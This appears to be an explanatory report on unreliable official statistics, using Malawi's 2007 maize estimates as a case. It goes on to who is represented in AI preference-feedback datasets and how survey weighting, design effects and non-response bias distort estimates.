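### Malawi's maize surplus

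Malawi greatly expanded its subsidies for fertiliser and improved seed in the 2005/06 growing season. The following season had good rains, and the ministry of agriculture estimated the 2007 maize harvest at a record 3.4 million tonnes. An agricultural census covering the same season found only 2.1 million tonnes, according to Jerven's *The Political Economy of Agricultural Statistics* (2012).

The two figures came from different methods. Dorward and Chirwa (2010), in *A review of methods for estimating yield and production impacts*, explain that the ministry's local staff estimated areas and yields from a sample of plots, and officials scaled up these estimates to districts and the country. For the census, interviewers visited 25,000 households three times in 2007, measured plots by GPS and asked farmers how much they had harvested. They also cut and weighed the maize from small squares within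 some plots. Dorward and Chirwa calculate a main-season harvest of 2.0 million tonnes from the farmers' answers and 2.3 million from the squares, compared with the ministry's 3.2 million.

Jayne and Rashid (2010), in *The Value of Accurate Crop Production Forecasts*, attribute much of the difference to disagreement over the number of farms. The ministry assumed 3.6 million farm households, while the national statistics office had 2.5 million from the last population census. Dorward and Chirwa's figures for 2006/07 suggest that yields mattered more. The ministry had 23% more households than the agricultural census but less maize land per household, so its total area was only 9% larger, while its yield per hectare was about 40% higher. The ministry also estimated that hybrid maize yielded around three times as much as local varieties, while other studies put the ratio between about 1.2 and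 2. Its figures therefore made the improved seed that the programme subsidised look especially effective.

Neither study shows that officials inflated the harvest on purpose. Jayne and Rashid note that ministry staff may feel pressure to overestimate production if their superiors reward them for raising it, and that a government hoping for food aid has an incentive to underestimate it.

Malawi needed about 2.1 million tonnes of maize a year, so the ministry's estimate implied a surplus of 1.3 million. The government invited traders to supply 450,000 tonnes for export, but they couldn't find that much. By late 2007 they had exported 283,000 tonnes, and the government stopped further exports because prices at home were rising fast. If the harvest was really 2.1 million tonnes, there had been no surplus, and the exports left the country about 13% short of what it needed, before any imports.

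A surplus is the difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either can create a false surplus. In Jayne and Rashid's hypothetical example, supply and demand are both 2.6 million tonnes, but the government overestimates the harvest by 400,000 tonnes and underestimates consumption by 200,000, so it sees a surplus of 600,000. It exports 500,000 and leaves the country short of about a fifth of its food.

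In May 2008 Malawi's government announced another surplus, of 500,000 tonnes. Expecting low prices, it told the state marketing board to buy maize to protect farmers' incomes. The board offered $140 a tonne, found too few sellers and raised its offer in steps to $280. By early August the board and the national food reserve had together bought only 60,000 tonnes, and their bidding had helped to push prices up. Maize in southern markets cost more than $550 a tonne, over three times the average for 2000–2007.

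Many Malawians blamed private traders. The government banned private maize trading in August, then allowed it in September within official price limits. Market prices were already above the upper limit, so many traders stopped buying. Traders told researchers that officials had refused import licences because the official figures showed enough maize in the country. In October a government committee estimated that 1.5 million people were at risk of going hungry. The president had received international awards for solving the country's food problem, so it was awkward for him that the government had to recognise one before relief organisations could ask donors for money to buy food.

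Malawi's high prices could have had causes other than a small harvest, since food prices were rising worldwide in 2008 and traders may have held back stock. But in early 2008 its prices were also about $100 a tonne above those in neighbouring Zambia and Mozambique, and maize was coming in from Mozambique and Tanzania, which is hard to explain if Malawi had a record surplus. Jayne and Rashid conclude only that the official estimates were "somewhat overestimated", but they wrote before the agricultural census results were widely available.

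The subsidy's apparent success also had political effects. *Fertilizer subsidies in Malawi* (Benson, De Weerdt and colleagues, 2024) reports that President Bingu wa Mutharika made the subsidy an important part of his successful 2009 re-election campaign and promoted it as a model for other African countries. The agricultural census report didn't come out until the second half of 2010, after the election. Between 2006 and 2013, seed and fertiliser subsidies made up about half of Malawi's public spending on food and agriculture.

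Later evidence on the subsidy is less favourable. Benson and colleagues find little correlation between its annual cost and harvest size since 2004. They cite an evaluation in which farmers gained 2.7 kilograms of maize for each kilogram of subsidised fertiliser, when good practice should yield about eight. At August 2021 prices, a farmer paying full price needed 5.4 kilograms of maize per kilogram of fertiliser to break even.

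The wrong harvest figure clearly influenced the decisions on exports and import licences. Its effect on the subsidy is harder to establish. Farmers wanted cheap fertiliser whatever the national total was, and the main parties still promised a universal subsidy in the 2019 and 2020 elections, long after the agricultural census. Even with accurate figures, the government would probably have kept some form of the programme, though it might have been harder to present as a model for Africa.

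### Jerven and his critics

Jerven's 2013 book on African GDP figures, *Poor Numbers*, angered several heads of statistics offices. That year the UN Economic Commission for Africa cancelled a talk by Jerven. Taylor's article, also called *Poor Numbers*, reports Jerven's claim that Lehohla had threatened to withdraw South Africa's delegates from the commission's meetings. Lehohla said that Jerven "has not done his research" but did not admit to lobbying against the talk. Zambia's statistics office complained that Jerven had relied on two junior employees, and suggested that he was a "hired gun" for European consultants. Jerven replied that every office he visited had invited him, and that senior managers had ignored his requests for interviews. Cameroon's statistics institute supported his right to make his case, but argued that African statistics were "not so bad after all".

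Critics made a more serious objection at a symposium of African statisticians in Botswana, which Jerven attended. They agreed that many statistical offices were weak and underfunded but said he had ignored a decade of progress, according to Addis Standard's *The fight for Africa’s statistics narrative*. They had a point about censuses, because 82% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa held one between 2005 and 2014, though some of that progress was lost in the 2020 round.

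Lehohla also argued that African countries couldn't take part in international statistical programmes if their data were so poor. This isn't very convincing, because international databases routinely fill gaps with estimates. He argued more convincingly that critics complain about old figures when a country doesn't rebase, then find the change too large to believe when it finally does. More frequent revisions would be smaller and easier to trust.

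Few of the critics challenged Jerven's central findings. Teams at the International Monetary Fund, the African Development Bank and the UN commission itself repeated his work and reached the same conclusions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Most of the dispute was about his tone, his motives and what he left out.

A better defence of weak statistics is that they can still show the right trend. An office that misses the same 40% of the economy every year will record an increase from 100 to 105 as an increase from 60 to 63, which is still 5% growth. Sandefur provides some evidence for this, finding that correcting errors in African price indices made growth and poverty reduction only "modestly slower" on average. In Cameroon, the poverty rate fell by more than half between 1996 and 2001 whether it is calculated with official prices (from 24.9% to 10.8%) or with prices from household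 surveys (from 19.3% to 9.4%).

Wrong statistics can still show a trend reliably if the error stays roughly constant, but Gavi's payments gave governments a reason to increase the error in vaccination figures. Official figures showed global DTP3 coverage rising from 81% to 90% after Gavi's launch, while surveys showed a rise from 69% to 74%. Coverage did improve, but by only about half as much as governments reported. Some decisions also depend on the level, not just the trend. Malawi's officials needed to know how much maize the country had, and a survey team setting quotas needs to know what share of adults live in each region.

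### What exposed the errors

The errors in vaccination, enrolment and harvest figures came to light because someone had measured the same thing in another way. A second figure is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Ethiopia had five sources of crop estimates in 2007/08. Its statistics office sent more than 2,000 interviewers to measure over 400,000 plots. The agriculture ministry relied on informal estimates by local staff, and its figure for wheat was 79% higher. A UN-supported mission started from the ministry's data and arrived at a figure 83% higher than the statistics office's. The mission also made its own field checks, so its figure has some value, but the two high estimates aren't two independent pieces of evidence against the low one.

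The reliability of statistics depends as much on incentives as on independence. Household surveys were a good check on the figures clinics and schools reported, partly because no clinic or school received more money when a survey found more vaccinated children or more pupils. If donors began to pay governments according to survey results, the surveys could become less reliable too.

A second measurement can also arrive too late. Malawi's agricultural census could have prevented the exports of 2007 only if its results had been ready that year. Market prices pointed to a problem within months, but officials attributed them to traders. Jayne and Rashid recommend checking crop forecasts against prices and other economic data, but warn that apparent contradictions can have innocent explanations. They also recommend better agricultural surveys, which are cheap compared with the mistakes they could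 prevent. Zambia spends about $380,000 a year surveying 10,000 farm households. At the Malawian marketing board's opening price in 2008, that would have bought about 2,700 tonnes of maize, or less than 1% of what Malawi had exported.

The vaccination comparison needed surveys from before and after Gavi's payments began. Sandefur and Glassman took them from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which have since lost their main funder.

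## Who is in the global feedback datasets?

A developer can match raters to a country's population only after recruiting people there. The main research datasets that aim to cover many countries include few people living in countries with weak population statistics. India is the main exception, with a third of the raters in one dataset.

### Seventy-five countries of birth

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people at the end of 2023 to talk with language models and rate the responses from 1 to 100. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Researchers still use PRISM, for example in *PRISM-X* (2026), which tests ways of adapting models to individual users.

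PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. For 40 of the birth countries, the dataset includes only people who had moved away.

Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, 19 in Nigeria, three in Ghana and one each in five other countries. Of the 88 participants living in Africa, 86 lived in South Africa, one in Tanzania and one in Lesotho. Sixty participants were born in Asia, excluding the Middle East, but the only Asian countries where any of them lived were Japan (11) and South Korea (7). Nobody reported living in Nigeria, India, Pakistan, Papua New Guinea or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where censuses are old or disputed.

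Kirk and colleagues screened for people who lived in the country where they were born, but some of Prolific's records were wrong or out of date, and 179 participants lived elsewhere. Without those errors, PRISM would have had no Nigerians or Indians.

The small numbers matter when researchers compare regions. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by how well participants liked them, and found that Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, while Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. The African result is based on at most 118 people and the Asian result on at most 60. The same analysis found that rankings from random samples of 100 people varied enough to reorder the top ten models, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. The African result also mostly reflects the views of South Africans, who made up about three quarters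 of the African participants.

### What "representative" was measured against

PRISM has census-matched samples for only the United Kingdom and the United States, the two countries where the recruitment platform Prolific offered samples matched by age, gender and ethnicity. These samples supplied 727 of the 1,500 participants. Prolific didn't offer them for Japan or Germany either, which both have good population statistics, so the limit came from the platform rather than from a lack of census data.

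The samples matched the British and American populations only roughly, even though both countries have good censuses. Prolific filled each quota separately, so a sample could have the right number of women and the right number of Black participants but the wrong number of Black women. When places for people over 65 took too long to fill, Prolific gave them to other groups. Kirk and colleagues checked the results against recent census data, found too many white, middle-aged Americans, and selected smaller groups of 243 British and 230 American participants that matched more closely. Some shares were still off by about seven percentage points. An exact match isn't possible with samples this small, because a group's share can be a fraction of a person, such as 0.83 for Black women aged 18 to 24. The censuses allowed the researchers to find and measure these errors. To run the same check in Nigeria,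 they would first have had to choose which population figures to believe.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project by researchers at Meta, used two samples that differ in what they represent. For one, a survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with a wedding toast, and picked the best of four responses. Zhang and colleagues call the survey samples nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race.

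The survey description lists those characteristics but not the population figures that YouGov matched them to. For India, those figures must have been based on the 2011 census or a household survey. Half of the Indian participants chose to answer in Hindi and half in English. Tamil speakers who read neither language could not have taken part, and matching by age and region does not reveal that they are missing.

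Community Alignment, the training dataset that Meta released, contains 233,319 comparisons by a different group of 3,603 workers from the same five countries. A data-labelling company hired them for between $28 and $90 an hour. The largest group, 1,192 workers, came from India.

Zhang and colleagues asked the company to match each country's users of generative AI, rather than its whole population, by age, gender, education and ethnicity. They had no figures on users' ethnicity, so they used national shares from the census or the best substitute. For India, the substitute divided people into Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other, which puts Punjabis and Bengalis in the same group.

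India's missing census matters less when the target is chatbot users. A new census would not directly change the figures on users' age or education, though it could change them indirectly if they came from a survey weighted to the census. A developer who wants to know what Indians in general prefer needs a different target, for which the census does matter.

The company missed its targets for India by a wide margin, even after a second round of recruitment aimed at groups underrepresented in the first. The goal was equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the Indian workers in the final dataset were men. About 74% were aged 18 to 34 and 82% were graduates. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected a smaller group from each country, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The Indian group has 775 people, 54% of them men. The share of graduates fell much less, to 74%, and only about 6%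 of the group are 55 or older.

Zhang and colleagues avoid calling the selected groups representative and warn readers not to treat them as fully so. But they also describe Community Alignment as the "most representative" dataset of its kind, which may well be true given the low standard set by earlier datasets.

### Using a survey instead of recruiting raters

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) bases its training data on the Integrated Values Survey instead of recruiting raters. The survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Interviewers usually collected these answers face to face, so the survey could include people who have never been online.

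The researchers took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. They sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to live, because an answer about, for example, how often someone prays doesn't indicate what a chatbot should recommend. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into preference data in two stages.

Suppose Awa, the imaginary farmer from the first section, told an interviewer that family is very important to her and work less so. In the first stage, a language model receives her demographic profile, a group of related questions and her answers. It writes a prompt, perhaps from someone whose job offer would mean moving away from elderly parents, along with a response that fits Awa's answers and a plausible one that doesn't. The model writes five of these triplets for each group of questions. In the second stage, a model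 expands both short responses into the longer replies typical of a chatbot, without changing their positions. To avoid copying the habits of a single model, the researchers picked at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2. All the text is in English.

The result is about 500,000 triplets from only 2,000 people. More triplets per person give a model more data on that person's views without adding anyone else's. If half of a country's people hold some opinion, the share in a simple random sample of 100 can easily be 40% or 60%.

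Agarwal and colleagues chose the 100 people to preserve the survey's mix of sex, age and education, so if the survey reached too many educated people in a country, PLURAL does too. They did not consider region or urban or rural residence when selecting people.

The conversion keeps much of the original information. A simple statistical model could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the triplets. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language models also have to invent details that no respondent mentioned, such as the job offer in Awa's example. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that some of these details don't fit the culture.

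To test the models, the researchers wanted evaluators to compare responses from different models and say which was more typical of values in their country. They found 176 evaluators on Prolific, from India, Brazil and Japan, but too few in Malaysia or Zimbabwe to run the test. So the training data includes answers from 100 Zimbabweans, but no Zimbabwean judged what a model had learned from them. The remaining test for those two countries compared the model's answers with national scores published in 2004 and derived from questionnaires given to middle managers, who are a poor sample of a country where many people farm.

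### Why recruiters can't find people

The most direct reason many countries are missing or barely represented in these datasets is that platforms have few or no workers there. When Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM, Prolific had 100,585 fluent English speakers living in the country where they were born. Seven in ten were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Only 32 were in Asia, and all 6,584 in Africa were in South Africa, so no quota could have produced a Nigerian sample.

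A country's representation in these datasets can change without any improvement in its statistics. PRISM found nobody living in India through Prolific in 2023. PLURAL recruited 68 evaluators there for a study published in 2026, though India had held no census in between.

Language requirements narrow the pool further. PRISM required fluent English because it was testing models in English. Community Alignment collected many of its comparisons in other languages, including Hindi, but its workers still needed some English. The instructions were in English, and the company's staff wanted to check the workers' written explanations. An Indian who spoke only Hindi therefore could not be hired to rate responses in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this rule also made it harder to find people with less schooling.

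Giving feedback takes time and a good internet connection. PRISM's task took 70 minutes on average and involved live conversations with models. Community Alignment's workers over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call. Some of these workers finished late or not at all.

Payment requirements probably exclude some people too. A platform has to check workers' identities and pay them legally, and someone without a bank account or a suitable payment service may be unable to collect the money. These studies give no figures on how many people this affects, so we can only guess how much it matters.

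Researchers can avoid the platforms by advertising directly. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) did this in *Alignment Debt*, which studies the extra work users do when AI systems don't suit their language, culture or internet connection. They advertised their survey on X and Facebook, shared it through university, professional and technology networks, and offered it in English and French. It was open to adults in Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal who had used an AI chatbot.

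The researchers received 2,327 responses and, after checks for duplicates, suspected fraud and rushed answers, analysed 411, with 282 from Kenya and 129 from Nigeria. They dropped Ghana, with 12 people, and Senegal, with 54, because the samples were too small to analyse. If six of the 12 people in Ghana had reported some problem, the true share among similar users could have been anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

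Advertising recruited respondents in two countries that Prolific had not reached, but they were not a cross-section of the population. More than 95% were under 35, 85% had studied beyond secondary school, and 79% used AI every day. Oyemike and colleagues describe them as likely to be the most advantaged AI users in the two countries. Even in this group, 29% said that AI tools needed a stronger internet signal than they had, and 16% said that answers took too long to load. People with worse connections were less likely to see the advertisement or finish the survey, so both problems are probably more common in the wider population.

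### Who is left

PRISM's participants are older than the Kenyans and Nigerians in that survey, but half are under 35, and 59% have a university degree. Only 19 of the 1,500 left school with no more than a primary education. About 86% speak English natively or fluently. The participants in all these online samples are probably also more urban than their countries' populations, since towns usually have better internet connections and more graduates. This is an inference, because the published breakdowns cover age, gender and schooling but not whether people live in a town or a village.

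A farmer like Awa could realistically enter these datasets only through the household survey behind PLURAL. She would need fluent English for PRISM and some English for Community Alignment, and the advertisements for the Kenyan and Nigerian survey went to people who were already online. Graduates in Lagos or Nairobi are more likely to be included. Their preferences count as much as anyone's, but a developer makes a mistake by labelling their answers "Nigeria" or "Kenya" and assuming that farmers would have chosen the same responses.

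### Where developers' own raters live

Little public information exists about who does commercial rating work. Kirk and colleagues compiled what five studies published between 2020 and 2022 disclosed about their raters. All the raters in two Anthropic studies were in the United States, and all those in a DeepMind study were in the United Kingdom. OpenAI's raters came from more countries. Among the InstructGPT raters who gave a country, 22% named Bangladesh, 22% the Philippines and 17% the United States, with one person each from seven other countries, including India and Zimbabwe.

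Hiring through a vendor can reach countries that academic recruitment misses. But the four people from Bangladesh on OpenAI's team of 40 can't represent their country, and OpenAI did not hire them to do so.

Only 19 of InstructGPT's 40 raters supplied any demographic details, and the figures are several years old. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that companies still disclose little about how they use feedback, which has often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a leading developer in late 2026 has thousands of raters in Kenya or none.

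## What happens when answers are weighted to a wrong population?

A developer whose raters are mostly urban graduates can try to correct the results with post-stratification weighting, which gives each group's answers more or less weight until the sample matches a benchmark set of population shares. Mistakes in those shares carry over to the weighted result.

### How a wrong share changes the estimate

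Suppose a group makes up a share p of the sample and a share q of the population. Each of its members gets the weight

w = q / p

and the weighted average of all the answers is

weighted mean = Σ(w × y) / Σw

where y is a person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Σ means adding up over all respondents. This gives the same result as working out each group's own average and combining the averages in proportion to q. The sample shares cancel out, so a lopsided sample doesn't bias the average as long as the people who answered are typical of their group.

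Suppose 70% of urban people and 40% of rural people in a country approve of a policy. If 60% of the population is rural, true approval is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52%. But if the last census missed many villages and put the rural share at 45%, the weighted estimate is 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 40 = 56.5%.

With two groups, the error is the mistake in the share multiplied by the gap in opinion. Here that is 15 points times 0.3, or 4.5 points. Surveying more people doesn't reduce this error. It only reduces the error from chance, which is up to about 3 points either way with 1,000 randomly chosen people and about 0.3 points with 100,000. With 100,000 people, the estimate will almost certainly fall between 56.2% and 56.8%, which is still about 4.5 points from the true figure.

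As with Gallup's sample in Chad, weighting to faulty figures can make an estimate more or less accurate. If only 5% of the respondents are rural, the unweighted estimate is 68.5%, and weighting to the faulty census lowers it to 56.5%, much closer to the truth. If the sample has the correct 60% of rural people, the unweighted estimate is right, and weighting introduces the whole 4.5-point error.

Sarig and colleagues point out that weights depend on who answered, not on what they said, so an analyst can use one set of weights for every question in a survey. This is convenient, but a mistake in the rural share then carries into the weights for every question. The resulting error grows with the gap between urban and rural answers, from zero where the two groups agree to 7.5 points where they differ by 50.

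### What weighting costs in precision

Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, because a few people may have to represent many. In a sample of n people, a group with the sample share p has n × p members. If answers vary equally within every group, with variance s², then the variance of that group's average is s² / (n × p). Each group's average counts in proportion to q, so the variance of the combined estimate is

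(s² / n) × Σ(q² / p)

where Σ now means adding up over the groups. A simple random sample of n people would have a variance of about s² / n. The design effect is therefore Σ(q² / p), and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents are rural, and the developer knows that the true rural share is 60%. Each rural respondent gets a weight of 12 and each urban respondent a weight of 0.42. The design effect is 0.6²/0.05 + 0.4²/0.95, or about 7.4, and the effective sample size is about 136. The margin of error grows from 3 points to about 8. Almost all of this loss of precision comes from the rural group, because the average of only 50 people makes up 60% of the estimate.

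With the faulty rural share of 45%, the design effect would be only 4.4 and the effective sample size 229. The survey would look more precise than with the correct weights, although its estimate would be further from the truth. The design effect can't reveal this mistake, because its formula treats the population shares as correct.

The formula also rests on assumptions that CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide to software for survey statisticians, calls extremely restrictive. One is that answers vary equally in every group. This is roughly true in the example, where the variance is 0.21 among urban people and 0.24 among rural people, but often false in business surveys, where answers can vary far more in some industries than in others. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* notes that unequal weights can be efficient in business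 surveys, and that other surveys, such as telephone polls, need weighting to population counts to correct coverage errors. A high design effect therefore does not justify leaving the weights out.

### A country's size and its make-up

A wrong national total, like Togo's old one, distorts only averages that combine several countries. Nigeria's population is officially around 230 million, but some sceptics put it at 175 million. If Nigerians differ from everyone else by 20 points on some question, using the lower figure shifts the world average by about 0.13 points, because Nigeria's share of the world's population falls from 2.8% to 2.1%. The West African average shifts by about 1.4 points, because Nigeria's share of the region falls from 50% of about 460 million people, using the official figure, to 43% of a smaller total.

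A mistake in the make-up of the population changes the national average. Lagos had 6.4% or 11.8% of Nigeria's people in 2006, depending on whether the national census or the state's own count was right. If answers in Lagos differ from those in the rest of Nigeria by 20 points, the choice between these figures moves the national average by about 1.1 points. If rural and urban answers differ by 20 points, a 15-point mistake in the rural share would move the average by 3 points.

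Many international datasets include a similar number of people from each country, as PLURAL does with 100 respondents per country. A country's total population then matters only when someone calculates a regional or world average.

### Scoring a sample against a benchmark

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a single score for how closely a sample matches a benchmark:

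GRI = 1 − ½ Σ|p − q|

The half-sum is the share of the sample that would have to belong to different groups for the sample to match the benchmark exactly. If 5% of a sample is rural and the benchmark is 60%, the score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

Hadfield and Konya tested the index on seven waves of Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). Each wave has about 1,000 participants from 50 to 70 countries. On its *Global Dialogues* page, CIP says the project is meant to ensure that AI development serves everyone, and it invites other organisations to add questions. How people can use the survey therefore depends a good deal on whether its sample resembles the world's population.

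The average score for Global Dialogues depended on how participants were grouped. It was 0.99 by gender alone and 0.83 by continent. When Hadfield and Konya grouped people by country, gender and age together, it fell to 0.34, so about two thirds of the sample was in the wrong groups. That grouping produces 2,699 groups, far more than there are participants, so even a perfectly planned sample of 1,000 could score only about 0.79. The Global Dialogues average was about 43% of that maximum. CIP reports a score of 0.30 for the eighth wave, which had 904 participants.

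They also calculated how much they would lose by correcting the mismatch with weights, and did the same for the World Values Survey and Afrobarometer. All the scores below use groups defined by country, gender and age.

| Survey | Respondents | Countries | Score | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, average of seven waves | 1,075 | about 59 | 0.34 | 3.04 | 189 |
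| World Values Survey, average of seven waves | 57,600 | about 40 | 0.20 | 2.71 | 5,695 |
| Afrobarometer, Round 9 | 53,444 | 39 | 0.53 | 2.01 | 16,152 |

Dividing 1,075 by 3.04 gives about 354, not 189. CIP's *Methodology* page describes this simple division, but the paper uses a different formula:

effective sample size = N × f / design effect

f is the fraction of respondents whose group has a match in the benchmark. An effective sample of 189 implies that f is about one half. The paper doesn't explain why so many respondents have no match, but the survey and the benchmark could name countries or divide ages differently. Hadfield and Konya write that reweighting uses up roughly two thirds of the data budget, which counts only the loss from the design effect. The total loss, from 1,075 to 189, is more than four fifths.

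Even 189 doesn't account for groups with no respondents, because Hadfield and Konya remove those groups and rescale the rest to 100% before calculating the design effect. In the country with 60% rural people, a survey of 1,000 people, all urban, would have a design effect of 1 and an effective sample size of 1,000, but would put approval at 70% instead of 52%. At best, a researcher can calculate how far the missing people's answers might have moved the result. The index does reflect their absence, since this survey would score only 0.40, so Hadfield and Konya have good reason to recommend publishing both numbers.

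The World Values Survey has more than 50 times as many respondents per wave as Global Dialogues but scores lower, because it covers fewer countries. Afrobarometer's score isn't directly comparable with either, because Hadfield and Konya measured the survey against the population of its 39 countries, not the whole world. CIP attributes much of Afrobarometer's mismatch to surveying a similar number of people in every country, although Nigeria has hundreds of times as many people as Cabo Verde.

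The surveys differ most in how well they represent rural people. Afrobarometer scores 0.94 by urban and rural residence alone, and Global Dialogues scores 0.63. When Hadfield and Konya divided Global Dialogues by country and residence together, the design effect averaged 11.4 and the effective sample size was about 96. They attribute this to severe underrepresentation of rural people in online surveys.

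All these scores measure the distance from a benchmark, which may differ from the population. In the example with the faulty census, a sample with 45% rural people gets a perfect score of 1, while a sample with the true share of 60% gets 0.85. A survey that sets its quotas from a census will score well against a benchmark based on the same census, even if the census was wrong. Afrobarometer's score of 0.94 may be partly due to this, because the UN's estimates of urban and rural population also rely heavily on national censuses.

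The index's benchmarks for age and gender are UN estimates for 2023, while those for urban and rural residence date from 2018 and those for religion, from the Pew Research Center, date from 2010. Hadfield and Konya recommend updating benchmarks every five years and warn that the religious data may overstate the number of believers where people have since left their faith. They leave it to future work to account for uncertainty in the population shares based on the quality of each census. For now, the index treats the figures for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which last held a census in 1984, as being as certain as Germany's.

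An error in a country's total population has little effect on a world score. Cutting Nigeria's population from 230 million to 175 million, for example, could change the score by less than 0.01. Errors matter more within countries, but the published software includes only global benchmarks, so a developer who wants to check a sample's regional makeup has to find the regional figures and judge their quality.

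### Weights of 17 in India

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a heavily weighted opinion survey about AI. In December 2025, the panel company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults online, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, aiming at safety made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen.

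Dynata set quotas for age, gender and education but found few people with little schooling. They made up 5.2% of the sample in India, 3.8% in South Africa and 3.0% in the United Kingdom. The company then weighted each sample by the same three characteristics, adjusting the weights for each characteristic in turn until all three matched its targets. Weights in India ranged from 0.28 to 17.36, so one person's answers could count 62 times as much as another's.

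When weights average 1, the design effect is 1 plus the square of their standard deviation, which equals Σ(q² / p). Lundgren and Tallberg report a standard deviation of 2.39 for India, so the design effect is about 6.7 and the 2,060 respondents give an effective sample of about 307. The effective sample is about 306 for South Africa's 2,026 respondents and about 444 for the United Kingdom's 2,029, while Germany's is almost as large as its actual sample. The spread of the Indian weights also suggests that Dynata's target put more than half of Indian adults in the lowest education group. If so, the about 107 respondents in that group carried more weight than the other 1,950 combined.

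Lundgren and Tallberg repeated their analysis without weights. The results pointed in the same direction and were similar or slightly stronger, and the margins of error were narrower, particularly in India and South Africa. The preferences for safety in India and China, and for government authority over technology firms in India, fell just short of statistical significance with weights but became significant without them. Lundgren and Tallberg report no such change for South Africa. China's weights varied too little to have reduced precision much, but its safety result was already close to the threshold. In India, the survey provides evidence that people prefer rules written by governments only when the answers are unweighted.

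They describe the weighted results as more conservative, which is true of the margins of error, but wider margins don't correct a wrong target. When they explain the weights, they don't name the population figures behind the education targets. A mistake in those targets probably did little damage. Raising the least educated group from 5% of the sample to more than half of the weighted total hardly changed the direction or size of the preferences, so moving the target by another ten points should change them even less. This reasoning assumes that the 107 people in an online panel answer like the hundreds of millions of Indians they represent.

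### When the people who answer aren't typical

Correct population shares don't help if the people who answer differ from the rest of their group. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives a formula for the resulting error in an unweighted average:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the population size, n is the number of people who answered, σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. In a simple random sample, ρ is close to zero. If people who would say yes are slightly more willing to take part, ρ is positive.

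When the population is large, even a tiny correlation between people's answers and whether they respond can make an estimate much less accurate. In Meng's example from the 2016 US presidential election, surveys cover about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, and Trump supporters are slightly less likely to report their choice. With a correlation of −0.005, the estimate is only as accurate as one from a simple random sample of about 400 people. Meng warns that a large sample can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

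The American vaccination campaign of 2021 let researchers measure this error in real surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of adults who had received a first dose. One survey recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, and by mid-May its estimate was 17 points too high. The Census Bureau's survey had about 75,000 respondents per wave, and its estimate was 14 points too high. A poll by the news site Axios and the research company Ipsos had only about 1,000 respondents per wave. Its estimate was off by 4.2 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

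A correlation of only about 0.01 between whether people respond and what they would answer is enough to produce a 17-point error in the Facebook survey. In April, an estimate from its 250,000 weekly responses was only as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

The United States has good population figures, so faulty benchmarks can't explain most of this. The Facebook survey omitted education from its weights, and people without a four-year college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. To separate the effects of weighting and recruitment, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The poll's estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook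 survey in the same period. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to people who have none at home.

### The same test in India

Facebook also ran its survey in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared the results with the government's vaccination records. Between May and September 2021, the survey had about 25,000 respondents a week but a median effective sample size of two, and it overestimated first-dose coverage by an average of 37 percentage points.

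Facebook weighted the sample by age and gender, yet men still made up 66% of the weighted sample, against 52% of Indian adults. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gender on people's Facebook profiles, which the company used for the weights, often differed from the gender they reported in the survey, partly because Indians share phones and accounts. The weighted sample was also 74% college-educated, compared with 13% of adults in the 2011 census.

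A smaller telephone survey by the Indian polling organisation CVoter had about 2,700 respondents a week. CVoter weighted the answers by age, gender, education, income, social group and rural residence, using the 2011 census and national sample surveys. Its weighted sample matched the census almost exactly, but its estimates were still 14 points too high on average.

The age of the census is unlikely to explain the overestimate. Suppose the urban share had risen from 31% to 36% since 2011, and the vaccination rate was 30 points higher among urban people. Correcting the share would raise the estimate by 1.5 points, making it less accurate. More likely, people who answered the phone differed from others of the same age and schooling, or some of them claimed a vaccination they hadn't had.

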